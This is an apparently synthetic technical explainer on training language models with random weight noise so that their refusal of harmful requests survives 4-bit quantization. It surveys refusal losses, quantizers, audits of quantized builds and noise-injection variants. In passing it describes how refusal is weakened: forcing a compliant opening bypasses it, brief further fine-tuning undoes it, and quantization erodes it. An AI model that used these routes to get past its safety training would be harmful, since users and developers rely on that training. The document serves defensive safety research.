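# Adding random weight noise during safety fine-tuning so that refusal survives quantization

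## Refusal training, quantization and the case for weight noise

Weight-noise training is a way of fine-tuning a neural network. At every training step, the developer adds small random numbers to the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, and removes them after the step. Developers can use this method during safety fine-tuning, the stage at which a language model learns to refuse harmful requests. Many people who run a chat model on their own computer use a quantized copy, whose weights are coarse approximations of the originals, and such a copy sometimes refuses different requests from the model that the developer tested. The hope is that a model that learned to refuse while its weights were randomly disturbed will keep refusing harmful requests after quantization disturbs its weights.

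### How a model learns to refuse

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Safety fine-tuning is further training on examples or preferences that teach it to refuse. In the supervised version the developer collects harmful requests, writes a refusal for each, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make those refusals more probable. For a request $x$ and a refusal with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss (the number that training pushes down) is

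$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the refusal, given the request and the tokens before it.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same request, one that refuses ($y^+$) and one that complies ($y^-$). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer fits a reward model to such comparisons and then trains the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation leaves out the reward model and minimises

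$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the compliant reply. Both losses depend on the model's behaviour at a single setting of the weights, the current one. Neither contains a term for what the model would do if every weight were slightly off.

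Instruction and safety training has more to add for some base models than for others. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, on 200 direct harmful requests, the base models refused 97.5% of the time for Qwen, 47.5% for LLaMA and 29.5% for Ministral. They may already refuse some requests because their pretraining included safety-oriented material. Instruction and safety training then raised all three rates.

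The effect of refusal training can be shallow. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) builds on earlier research which found that refusal sits mostly in the first few tokens of a reply, and that forcing a compliant opening bypasses it. Refusal is also easy to undo by accident. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that fulfilled none of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark until they were fine-tuned further on 100 harmless examples. They then fulfilled more than 52%, even when the examples were those whose training gradients conflicted least with safety. This result doesn't carry over directly to quantization, because fine-tuning is a directed change to the weights and rounding is not, but it shows that a small amount of further training can undo much of a model's refusal.

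Those percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests that a judge classifies as fulfilled. The judge is usually another language model, and the rate depends on how it classifies replies. Kaya's judge sorted replies into complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent, and counted the first two as fulfilment. Incoherent replies count as neither attack successes nor refusals, so the attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%. On one set of replies from Qwen2.5-3B, this judge labelled 21.1% harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful by hand. Most of the disagreement was over replies that hit the length limit just after starting to comply.

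### Rounding a group of weights to 4 bits

The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, normally publishes the weights at 16 bits each and largely can't control what others do with them. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the size and nearly as capable, and Kaya notes that a third party often makes it with a single command. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, produced eleven 4-bit checkpoints in about 12 hours on a graphics processor rented at 77 cents an hour, for a total of roughly nine dollars.

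A quantizer replaces each weight with one of a small set of values, sixteen if it uses four bits. Quantizers usually divide the weights into small groups (of 64 in Kaya's default format) and give each group its own set of values. For example, the weights in a group of eight might range from −0.120 to 0.180. Sixteen evenly spaced values across that range have fifteen gaps between them, so the step size is 0.300 / 15 = 0.020, and the values are −0.12, −0.10, −0.08 and so on up to 0.18.

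| Original weight | −0.120 | −0.052 | −0.013 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code (0–15) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Quantized weight | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Rounding error | 0 | −0.008 | −0.007 | −0.004 | +0.009 | +0.002 | +0.005 | 0 |

The file stores the codes and two more numbers for the group, a scale $s$ (here 0.02) and a zero-point $z$ (here −0.12). Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the whole operation as $Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}((w - z)/s) + z$. When the values are evenly spaced, the scale equals the step size. With groups of 64 weights, storing the scale and zero-point brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight.

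The rounding error, the quantized weight minus the original, never exceeds half a step in this scheme. But the step depends on the largest and smallest weights in the group. If the largest weight were 0.48 instead of 0.18, the step would double to 0.04. The maximum error for the other seven weights would also double, even though those weights hadn't changed.

Round-to-nearest, the procedure just shown, treats every weight separately. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and, after each rounding, adjusts the remaining weights so that the layer's output on some sample text changes as little as possible. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that multiply the largest activations (the intermediate values that a network computes from its input) and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally.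 Its variants, such as Q4_K_M, store scales for small blocks of weights and can use more bits for some parts of the network than for others.

In quantization labels, W4A16 means that weights are rounded to 4 bits and activations stay at 16, while W4A4 means that both are rounded to 4, which is much harsher. When Wee and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B to W4A4, accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, dropped from 62.6% to 37.5% with plain round-to-nearest and to 36.6% with GPTQ. Average accuracy on eleven ordinary tasks also fell by almost half, so the quantization damaged the models generally rather than removing only their refusals. Weight noise could in any case imitate only the rounding of weights in W4A4, not the rounding of activations.

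### What audits of quantized models find

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models. Four of their methods quantize a finished model and two build quantization into training. They assembled 1,067 difficult safety questions, collected human judgements of the answers, and also used three existing benchmarks. No method was consistently the safest across models, bit widths and benchmarks.

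Results were uneven across the 24 settings in an earlier version of the study. At 4 bits, QUIK, which rounds activations as well as weights, did best on Llama-3.1-8B and worst on Mistral-7B. AWQ did best on Mistral but lost safety on Llama. Some of QUIK's poor result on Mistral seems to reflect general damage to the model, because accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, also fell from 0.718 to 0.519, compared with 0.708 under AWQ. At 2 bits, Llama deteriorated markedly and Mistral mildly.

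These scores measure whether an answer is safe, which is broader than whether it is a refusal. The multiple-choice results measure refusal even less well. On SafetyBench, the 4-bit models scored higher on average than the originals, but the test did not distinguish ordinary Llama from a copy with its refusal behaviour deliberately removed. This weakens any evidence from SafetyBench, including that in the W4A4 results above.

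Kadadekar measured refusal directly in six models from four families, none beyond the 7-billion-parameter class, comparing GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ builds with a baseline for each model, 51 combinations in all. Each model answered harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard list, and a language model judged the replies. A separate set of ordinary tasks measured the quality of the text. In nine builds, refusal fell by at least 10 points while quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline, so a quality check alone would not have detected the loss. A tenth build came close to meeting these criteria.

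| Format | Builds compared with a baseline | Largest change in judged refusal, either direction (points) | Builds with stable quality and a refusal loss of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.60 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.82 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.73 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.73 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.18 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.36 | 1 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.82 | 3 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.36 | 4 |

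On the audit's direct refusal score, which gives somewhat larger numbers than the judge, Llama-3.2-1B lost 68 points under GPTQ and 62 under AWQ, while Mistral-7B lost 12 under GPTQ and 16 under AWQ. A second, stronger judge relabelled 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the original judge's on 89.9% of them, and all ten suspect builds stayed in their original categories.

The contrast between Q4_K_M and the other two 4-bit formats is the most useful result in the table, but also the hardest to interpret, because rounding may not account for all of it. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp and built the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints with different software. Llama-3.2-1B's quality score also rose by more than 8 points under both AWQ and GPTQ, which would be an odd effect of rounding. A difference in how the software formats the prompt, for instance, could both raise the quality score and lower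 refusal. The audit does not rule this out, so it is safer to read the large refusal losses as results for those builds than as the effect of 4-bit rounding in general.

Other work finds changes in the opposite direction. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, varied the two settings together. Kaya cites their audit among those that find either little change at 4 bits or, in some models, more refusal. *Silent Alarm* (2026) likewise states that compression can weaken or strengthen the tendency to refuse. The direction can differ even for the same model. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by more than 20 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, but a round-to-nearest build that Kaya tested complied with fewer jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round refusal) than the original. The two studies used different prompts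 and software.

A precaution against quantization should therefore aim for a quantized model that refuses the same requests as the original. Simply increasing refusal is not enough, because the quantized model may start refusing harmless requests that the original answered.

### The proposal

Existing remedies mostly act during or after quantization. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retrains a selected set of safety-critical weights in an already quantized model. Wee and colleagues change the quantizer's objective to keep the output close to the safety-tuned model and away from the base model. On Llama-3.1-8B at W4A4, this brought SafetyBench accuracy to 60.1%, against 57.5% for the best of the standard methods they tried. Both remedies work only if the person quantizing the model applies them, which a hobbyist converting a model with one command is unlikely to do.

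The developer could instead simulate quantization during training, but would then have to guess which format people will pick. Kharinaev and colleagues also found that two methods of this general kind, QLoRA and the straight-through estimator, did worse on safety.

Training with weight noise doesn't require cooperation from whoever quantizes the model or a guess about which quantization method they will use. At each step of safety fine-tuning, the developer adds a fresh random number to every weight, measures the refusal loss with these noisy weights, and uses the result to update the original weights. This favours weights that keep the model refusing across many random draws. For each prompt, training should widen the refusal margin, the amount by which the model's score for refusing exceeds its score for complying, until noise of that size no longer cancels it. The method relies on quantization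 error resembling random noise. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also groups the two, listing quantization and parameter noise among the generic perturbations that may be enough to weaken safety behaviour.

One open question is how large the noise should be. Its standard deviation, the noise scale, has to be large enough to cover the rounding error but small enough that the model can still learn and keep its other abilities. The step size is the obvious guide because it determines the size of a typical rounding error, but it varies from group to group, and the developer does not know which quantization format will set it. Rounding error also varies between neurons. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, though this was equally true of builds that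 still refused harmful prompts.

Real rounding error may also differ too much from random noise for the training to help. Rounding is deterministic, so the same weights and quantizer always give the same error, and GPTQ and AWQ deliberately shape that error. A model's behavior could stay the same under nearly every random perturbation of a given size and still change under the one that a particular quantizer applies. Kaya's experiments with matched perturbations (weight changes as large as the rounding error but with a different pattern) give some reason to take this possibility seriously.

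## How noise is added during refusal training, step by step

How well random noise can stand in for rounding error depends partly on how it is used in training. The basic loop is ordinary fine-tuning with two extra operations, adding the noise and then removing it. One update goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. Call the current weights $\theta$, the clean weights.
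2. Draw one random number for every weight, for instance from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise scale. Call the whole set of numbers $\epsilon$.
3. Add the noise, so that the model runs with the weights $\theta + \epsilon$.
4. Compute the refusal loss with these noisy weights (the forward pass) and then its gradient (the backward pass). For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.
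5. Remove the noise.
6. Move the clean weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, using the gradient from step 4.

In pseudocode:

```
for each training step:
    batch = next training examples
    eps   = sigma * fresh_normal_noise(shape of theta)
    theta = theta + eps
    loss  = refusal_loss(theta, batch)
    grad  = gradient of loss at theta
    theta = theta - eps
    theta = theta - learning_rate * grad
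```

The last line applies a gradient from one set of weights to a slightly different set. Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, treat this as a way of minimising the expected loss over the noise,

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \epsilon)\big],$$

which is the smoothed loss. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with billions of weights. But the noise doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a single noisy gradient is correct on average.

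The same loop works with direct preference optimisation. The noise should be added only to the model being trained, because the frozen reference copy must stay fixed for comparison. The refusal and the compliant reply should share one noise draw, so that the loss compares the two replies under the same noisy weights.

Rounding can also cause errors when noise is added or removed. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit training format, neighbouring values near 0.03 are about 0.00012 apart. Much smaller noise is lost to rounding when added, and subtracting larger noise may not restore the original weight exactly. Keeping a clean copy of the weights and storing the noisy version separately is safer.

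### The shape and number of draws

Gaussian noise is the usual choice. Uniform noise is closer to the error of an evenly spaced quantizer, which never exceeds half a step, whereas a Gaussian draw is occasionally much larger than its standard deviation. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and Ju, 2023) compared several distributions while fine-tuning an image classifier. On aircraft photographs, test accuracy was 60.4% with Gaussian noise and 60.3% with either uniform noise or Laplace noise (a sharper peak with heavier tails). Binomial noise kept the model from learning, with accuracy at 11.3%. So the choice between Gaussian and uniform noise probably matters little, although this experiment did not involve refusal or quantization.

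Its less encouraging result is that fine-tuning without any noise reached 59.8%, so one draw per step barely helped. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the randomness of a single draw was hiding the effect. Expanding the gradient around the clean weights shows how this could happen:

$$\nabla L(\theta + \epsilon) \approx \nabla L(\theta) + H\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\big(\epsilon^\top H \epsilon\big),$$

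where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The last term moves the weights towards places where noise does less damage, but its size is proportional to the square of the noise. The middle term has no useful direction, since it averages to zero, yet it is only proportional to the noise itself. When the noise is small, the middle term can easily drown out the last one.

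Computing a second gradient at $\theta - \epsilon$ and averaging the two cancels the unwanted term $H\epsilon$, because reversing the noise flips that term's sign and leaves the last term unchanged. With such pairs, aircraft accuracy rose to 62.3%. On retina images, accuracy was 61.7% without noise, 62.3% with single draws and 66.6% with pairs. Each pair requires two forward and two backward passes. These gains are in accuracy on new images rather than resistance to rounding, but the cancellation holds for any smooth loss, including a refusal loss.

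A developer can also average gradients over several independent noise draws. Large-model training usually splits each batch into smaller pieces, processes them in turn or on separate processors, and then adds up their gradients. If each piece gets its own draw, an update with eight pieces averages over eight draws without any additional passes.

### The clean loss, the data and the layers

Training only on noisy weights has a drawback, because the model that the developer publishes has no noise in it. Li and colleagues show that the noise can also keep training from settling. Their convergence guarantee includes an error term that does not shrink with more steps and is proportional to $\sigma^2$ times the number of weights. They therefore mix in the ordinary loss:

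$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \lambda L_\sigma(\theta) + (1-\lambda)L(\theta).$$

This multiplies the persistent error term by $\lambda^2$, so at the recommended $\lambda = 0.5$, the term falls to a quarter of its size. On CIFAR-100, an image classification benchmark, a ResNet-18 network scored 78.10% with ordinary training, 80.21% with noise alone and 81.18% with the mixture.

The mixture needs two gradients per update, and Li and colleagues computed them on different batches, which doubled the data used per step. The extra data doesn't seem to explain the gain, since using the same batch for both gradients in a related version of the method lowered accuracy only from 81.38% to 81.14%. For refusal, the clean term also helps by directly training the unquantized model to refuse.

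A typical fine-tuning set also contains ordinary requests with helpful answers, and the developer has to decide whether to add noise when training on those too. There seems to be no direct comparison of the two options for refusal. Adding noise only for harmful requests takes less compute if the noisy passes are run in addition to clean ones, but it risks making the model refuse too much. Training could lower the noisy loss by making refusal more likely on every prompt, because no noisy example would penalise refusing a harmless one. Including borderline harmless requests in the noisy batches seems like the better default, because the model is then trained under the same noise both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones.

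Noise should go mainly into the weights that the quantizer will round. Weight-only quantizers usually round the large matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers and leave small parameters, such as normalisation weights, at higher precision. *Aligned but Fragile* adds noise to only some layers. To choose them, it perturbs one layer at a time, once with random noise and once with a quantizer, and measures how much the loss on safety data rises each time. It then takes a weighted sum of the two increases and restricts both the noise and the updates to the layers with the highest sums. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these were layers 12, 24, 29 and 31. SNIP and WANDA, two standard measures of a weight's importance, selected largely different layers.

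Adding noise to only the selected layers saves effort, but it imitates quantization less closely because a quantizer rounds nearly all layers at once. The scores also depend on the quantizer used to compute them, which brings back some of the guesswork that weight noise was meant to avoid.

Li and colleagues propose a refinement that adds less noise to weights whose past gradients were large. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.21% to 80.71%. But large gradients tend to mark the weights to which the loss is most sensitive, and round-to-nearest doesn't make smaller errors on those weights. Reducing their noise during training could therefore leave the model unprepared for the rounding errors that affect the loss most.

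The noise can also vary over time. Li and colleagues start with little noise and increase it along a cosine curve. In safety fine-tuning, this would let the model learn to refuse before the noise reaches full strength.

### Noise with low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which they freeze each original matrix $W$ ($m \times n$) and train two thin matrices, $B$ ($m \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times n$), whose product is added to $W$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, the developer can merge the adapter into the model by storing $W + BA$ as a single matrix.

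Noise could go into the adapter matrices, but that reaches only a small part of the space in which rounding errors occur. Adding $\epsilon_B$ and $\epsilon_A$ to the two matrices changes the merged matrix by

$$B\epsilon_A + \epsilon_B A + \epsilon_B \epsilon_A,$$

which has rank at most $2r$. With $r = 8$, the disturbance can affect the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions out of 4,096. Rounding every entry of the merged matrix generally produces an error without any such restriction. A model could therefore withstand a great deal of adapter noise and still be fragile to quantization.

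Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Flat-LoRA*, instead put the noise on the merged matrix while training only the adapter:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[L(W + BA + \epsilon)\big].$$

Adding the same random numbers to the frozen matrix $W$ or to the merged matrix $W + BA$ gives the same result, because $(W + \epsilon) + BA = (W + BA) + \epsilon$. The choice of matrix matters only when the size of the noise depends on the weights. Flat-LoRA calculates the size from the merged matrix, giving each row noise with standard deviation $\sigma\|W'_i\|/\sqrt{n}$, where $W'_i$ is the merged row and $n$ is the number of weights in it. This is $\sigma$ times the row's root-mean-square weight, or 5% of it at $\sigma = 0.05$, the value used for Llama 2-7B. *Taming Sensitive Weights* (Wang and Yang, 2024) also trains an adapter under noise, but adds the noise only to the most sensitive weights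 of the frozen matrix.

If the adapter is merged before quantization, the noise should be sized to the merged matrix, because the quantizer sets its range from $W + BA$ and rounds the sum. Suppose the step size is 0.02 and the stored values include 0.02 and 0.04. An original weight of 0.031 rounds to 0.04, and it still does if the adapter raises it to 0.036, so the adapter's change to that weight is lost. If the adapter moves a weight across the midpoint between two stored values, the rounded weight changes by a full step. Some people instead quantize the frozen matrix $W$ and keep the adapter separate at 16 bits. Only $W$ is then rounded, so the noise should be sized to $W$ alone.

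Li and colleagues compared the two placements on a small language model, T5-Base. On MRPC, a paraphrase test, accuracy was 88.56% for ordinary LoRA, 88.81% with noise on the adapter and 89.59% with noise on the merged matrix. On CoLA, a grammar test, the scores were 82.87%, 83.19% and 83.61%, in the same order. These results fit the argument about rank, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and the tests measured ordinary accuracy without quantization. The argument about rank is therefore a stronger reason than the scores for choosing the merged matrix.

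### Estimating the same gradient from two loss values

Backpropagation isn't the only way to minimise the smoothed loss. Zeroth-order methods use forward passes only. They draw a random direction $v$ from a standard normal distribution, measure the loss on both sides of the current weights, and form the estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + \sigma v) - L(\theta - \sigma v)}{2\sigma}\, v.$$

If the loss is higher on the plus side, the update moves the weights towards the minus side, and the difference in loss determines how far.

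This estimate has the same average as the gradient that the noise-injection loop computes. To see why, write the smoothed loss as an integral, $L_\sigma(\theta) = \int L(u)\,p(u - \theta)\,du$, where $p$ is the probability density of the noise. Here $\theta$ appears only inside the density, so differentiating requires no derivative of $L$. For Gaussian noise the result is

$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + \sigma v)\,v\big].$$

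Since $-v$ is as likely as $v$, the gradient also equals $-\mathbb{E}[L(\theta - \sigma v)\,v]/\sigma$, and averaging the two expressions gives the two-sided estimate. Backpropagation through noisy weights and zeroth-order training therefore minimise the same objective when $\sigma$ is the same. This is why *Aligned but Fragile* can use a zeroth-order stage to make refusal more robust after ordinary safety fine-tuning.

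The zeroth-order estimate has a much higher variance than backpropagation because two loss values give only the slope along a single random line, while one backward pass gives the slope with respect to every weight. Suppose the loss is linear, with gradient $g$ and $d$ weights. Backpropagation returns exactly $g$ whatever the noise, whereas the zeroth-order estimate has variance $(d+1)\|g\|^2$. For a model with 8 billion weights, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity with the gradient of about one in 90,000. Averaging $p$ independent estimates divides the variance by $p$ but takes $2p$ forward passes.

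*Aligned but Fragile* relies on a variance bound proportional to $\sigma^2$, which would make the estimate almost exact for very small noise. This bound can't hold in general, because the variance in the linear example does not depend on $\sigma$. The paper's argument that one zeroth-order step can reduce sensitivity to noise still works with any finite variance, but the safe learning rate may be much smaller than the one given by the paper's formula.

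Zeroth-order training works better than the number of weights would suggest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) introduced a version called MeZO, which came within 5% of ordinary fine-tuning in one set of tests while using much less memory. A plausible explanation is that the loss has significant curvature in relatively few directions, which *Aligned but Fragile* also assumes in its convergence proof. Starting from a model that already refuses helps too, because the weights then need only a small correction.

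Skipping the backward pass saves memory because the computer doesn't have to keep the intermediate values of every layer. It also doesn't have to store the noise, as *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2024) explains. The program saves only the random seed and regenerates the same noise whenever it needs it. It adds the noise to the weights once, then subtracts it twice to shift them equally far in the opposite direction.

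### Noise on activations

Some methods add noise to a network's activations, or to the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), and leave the weights exact. For a layer with input $x$, weight noise gives

$$(W + \epsilon)x = Wx + \epsilon x,$$

so it disturbs the activations too, but in a particular pattern. The disturbance grows with the input, and the same $\epsilon$ applies to every token in the prompt. Independent activation noise changes from token to token, and some of it can average out. Rounded weights stay the same from token to token, so their errors are more like weight noise. Activation noise is a more natural model for the activation rounding in W4A4.

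The two kinds of noise also damage refusal differently. *Aligned but Fragile* applied each to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Weight noise that raised perplexity from 8.3 to 20.8 also raised the attack success rate from 8.3% to 22.3%, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Activation noise that raised perplexity to a similar level, 22.3, raised the attack success rate to 62.7%. A model that resists one kind of noise therefore may not resist the other.

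In *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models*, Pandey, Chavan and colleagues (2026) add activation noise to the attention scores, which determine how much each token influences the others. They add more noise where a small change in the scores would alter that influence most. The effect on general capability was small and uneven. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations under GPTQ, average benchmark accuracy rose from 64.81% to 66.36% for Llama-3.2-3B but fell from 66.65% to 66.11% for Qwen2.5-3B. They did not measure refusal.

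### Rounding in the forward pass

Quantization-aware training replaces the random noise with the rounding itself. At each step, the program rounds the weights, computes the loss with the rounded values and updates the unrounded originals. Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and ordinary backpropagation would leave the weights unchanged. The straight-through estimator avoids this by treating rounding, only in the backward pass, as if it left each weight as it was.

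Straight-through training is similar to weight-noise training in that both compute a gradient at a nearby point $\theta + e$ and apply it to $\theta$. The difference is that $e$ is random and changes at every step in weight-noise training, while in straight-through training it is the rounding error of one chosen quantizer.

Qiu, Rim and colleagues (2023), in *RAND*, compared straight-through training with random noise in speech recognition, using uniform noise as wide as the quantizer's step. In straight-through training, a weight near the midpoint between two stored values can keep flipping between them, because each rounded value produces a gradient towards the other. Random noise avoids this, but it disturbs even weights that already equal a stored value and would have no rounding error. The model also uses some of its capacity to resist disturbances in every direction, although quantization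 will move the weights in only one.

In Qiu and colleagues' harshest test, which used 4-bit weights and one scale per matrix, the word error rate on difficult recordings was 6.15% for the unquantized model, 8.41% after straight-through training and 9.74% after noise training. Much of the damage came from unusually large weights, which widen the rounding step for the whole matrix. When they let training shrink those weights, the error rate fell to 6.43% with straight-through training and 6.50% with noise training. Rounding during training then had almost no advantage over adding noise, even though the quantizer was known in advance.

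### What each variant costs

| Method | Forward passes per update | Backward passes per update | Memory compared with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | Same |
| One noise draw | 1 | 1 | A seed or a noisy copy of the weights |
| One draw and its negative | 2 | 2 | As for one draw, if run in sequence |
| $k$ separate draws on the same batch | $k$ | $k$ | As for one draw, if run in sequence |
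| Noisy loss plus clean loss | 2 | 2 | As for one draw, if run in sequence |
| Zeroth-order, $p$ pairs | $2p$ | 0 | Much less |
| Straight-through rounding | 1 | 1 | A rounded copy of the weights |

The two gradients of a pair, or of the mixed loss, don't depend on each other, so a developer with enough hardware can compute them at the same time. Using two gradients doubles the computation, but computing them in parallel keeps the training time from doubling.

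A single draw of noise adds little memory use or training time, even with adapters. Storing a full noise matrix would take up much of the memory that LoRA saves, so Flat-LoRA stores only the seed and one number per row and rebuilds the noise when needed. For Llama 2-7B on one graphics card, Li and colleagues found that this raised memory use from 23.49 to 23.61 GB and training time from 7 hours 22 minutes to 7 hours 33 minutes.

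Zeroth-order training saves memory but not necessarily time. In *Aligned but Fragile*, peak memory was 82,024 MiB for the gradient stage and 26,421 MiB for the zeroth-order stage. The gradient stage took 1,146.8 seconds for 100 steps and the zeroth-order stage about 152 seconds for 10, so each zeroth-order step took about a third longer. A developer who has enough memory for gradient training can backpropagate through noisy weights and get a far more precise gradient estimate in similar computing time. Zeroth-order refinement makes more sense for someone who can run the model but lacks the memory to backpropagate through it.

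## What random noise trains for, compared with worst-case perturbation

Weight-noise training minimises the smoothed loss, which for small noise is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Worst-case training also penalises curvature, but mainly in the direction where a perturbation raises the loss most.

### The penalty on curvature

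For one draw of weight noise $\epsilon$ with a small noise scale $\sigma$, the loss at the noisy weights is approximately

$$L(\theta+\epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top \epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^\top H\epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because each entry of $\epsilon$ averages to zero. The last term is a sum of pieces $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ij}\epsilon_i\epsilon_j$. When $i$ and $j$ differ, the two random numbers are independent and their product averages to zero. When they are the same, the product averages to $\sigma^2$. Only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

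$$L_\sigma(\theta) \approx L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian $H$. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, each of which measures how sharply the loss curves when one weight changes. It also equals the sum of the eigenvalues of $H$, which are the curvatures along its perpendicular eigenvectors.

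Suppose a model has only two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 2. At a noise scale of 0.1, the penalty is 0.005 × 102 = 0.51. Now suppose another setting of the weights fits the data equally well but has curvatures of 20 and 2. Ordinary training doesn't favour either setting, but noise training favours the second because its penalty is only 0.11.

The expansion is exact for a quadratic loss. For other losses it leaves out terms in $\sigma^4$ and higher powers, so it fails when the curvature changes noticeably over the distance the noise moves the weights. That distance is larger than $\sigma$ suggests, because noise on $d$ weights has a norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With 8 billion weights and a noise scale of 0.001, the noisy model is about 89 units from the clean one. The formula also misleads where the trace is negative, because minimizing it then favors ever more negative curvature,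 even though the actual loss can't fall below zero.

### What noise does to a refusal

The refusal margin makes this more concrete. For a given harmful prompt, let $m$ be the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying. If these are the only two outcomes, the supervised loss is

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Direct preference optimisation has a loss of the same form, except that it measures the margin relative to the reference model and multiplies it by $\beta$.

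Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, and $|g|$ its norm. A small perturbation $\epsilon$ changes the margin from $m$ to about $m + g^\top\epsilon$. With Gaussian noise, $g^\top\epsilon$ is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma|g|$. The refusal flips to compliance when the margin falls below zero, which happens with probability

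$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma|g|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$.

A larger margin or a smaller gradient lowers this probability, and noise training can produce either. Putting the noisy margin into the log loss and expanding as before gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell \approx \log(1+e^{-m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2|g|^2\,p(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

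where $p$ is the probability of complying without noise. The penalty shrinks when $|g|$ does, but it also shrinks when $m$ grows, because $p$ then approaches zero. With $m = 2$ and $\sigma|g| = 1$, the ordinary loss is 0.127 and the penalty 0.052, for a total of 0.179. Raising the margin to 3 lowers the total to 0.071. Halving $|g|$ lowers it only to 0.140. So the log loss gives training a strong incentive to widen the margin and a weaker one to make the margin less sensitive to the weights.

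Widening the margin and shrinking its gradient $g$ protect the refusal differently. With a wider margin, it takes a larger shift to make the model comply, but a perturbation $\delta$ still shifts the margin by $g^\top\delta$, as much as before. Halving $g$ halves the shift for every $\delta$, including any that a quantizer might produce. A higher margin under noise is therefore not evidence that the refusal has become less sensitive to the weights, and a developer would have to measure $|g|$ as well.

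Noise does discourage raising the margin simply by multiplying all the model's scores by the same factor. This scales the margin and its gradient equally, so noise flips exactly as many refusals as before. When the margin is positive, such scaling always lowers the ordinary loss, but it lowers the smoothed loss only up to a point, because the noise draws that flip the refusal add more loss as the scores grow.

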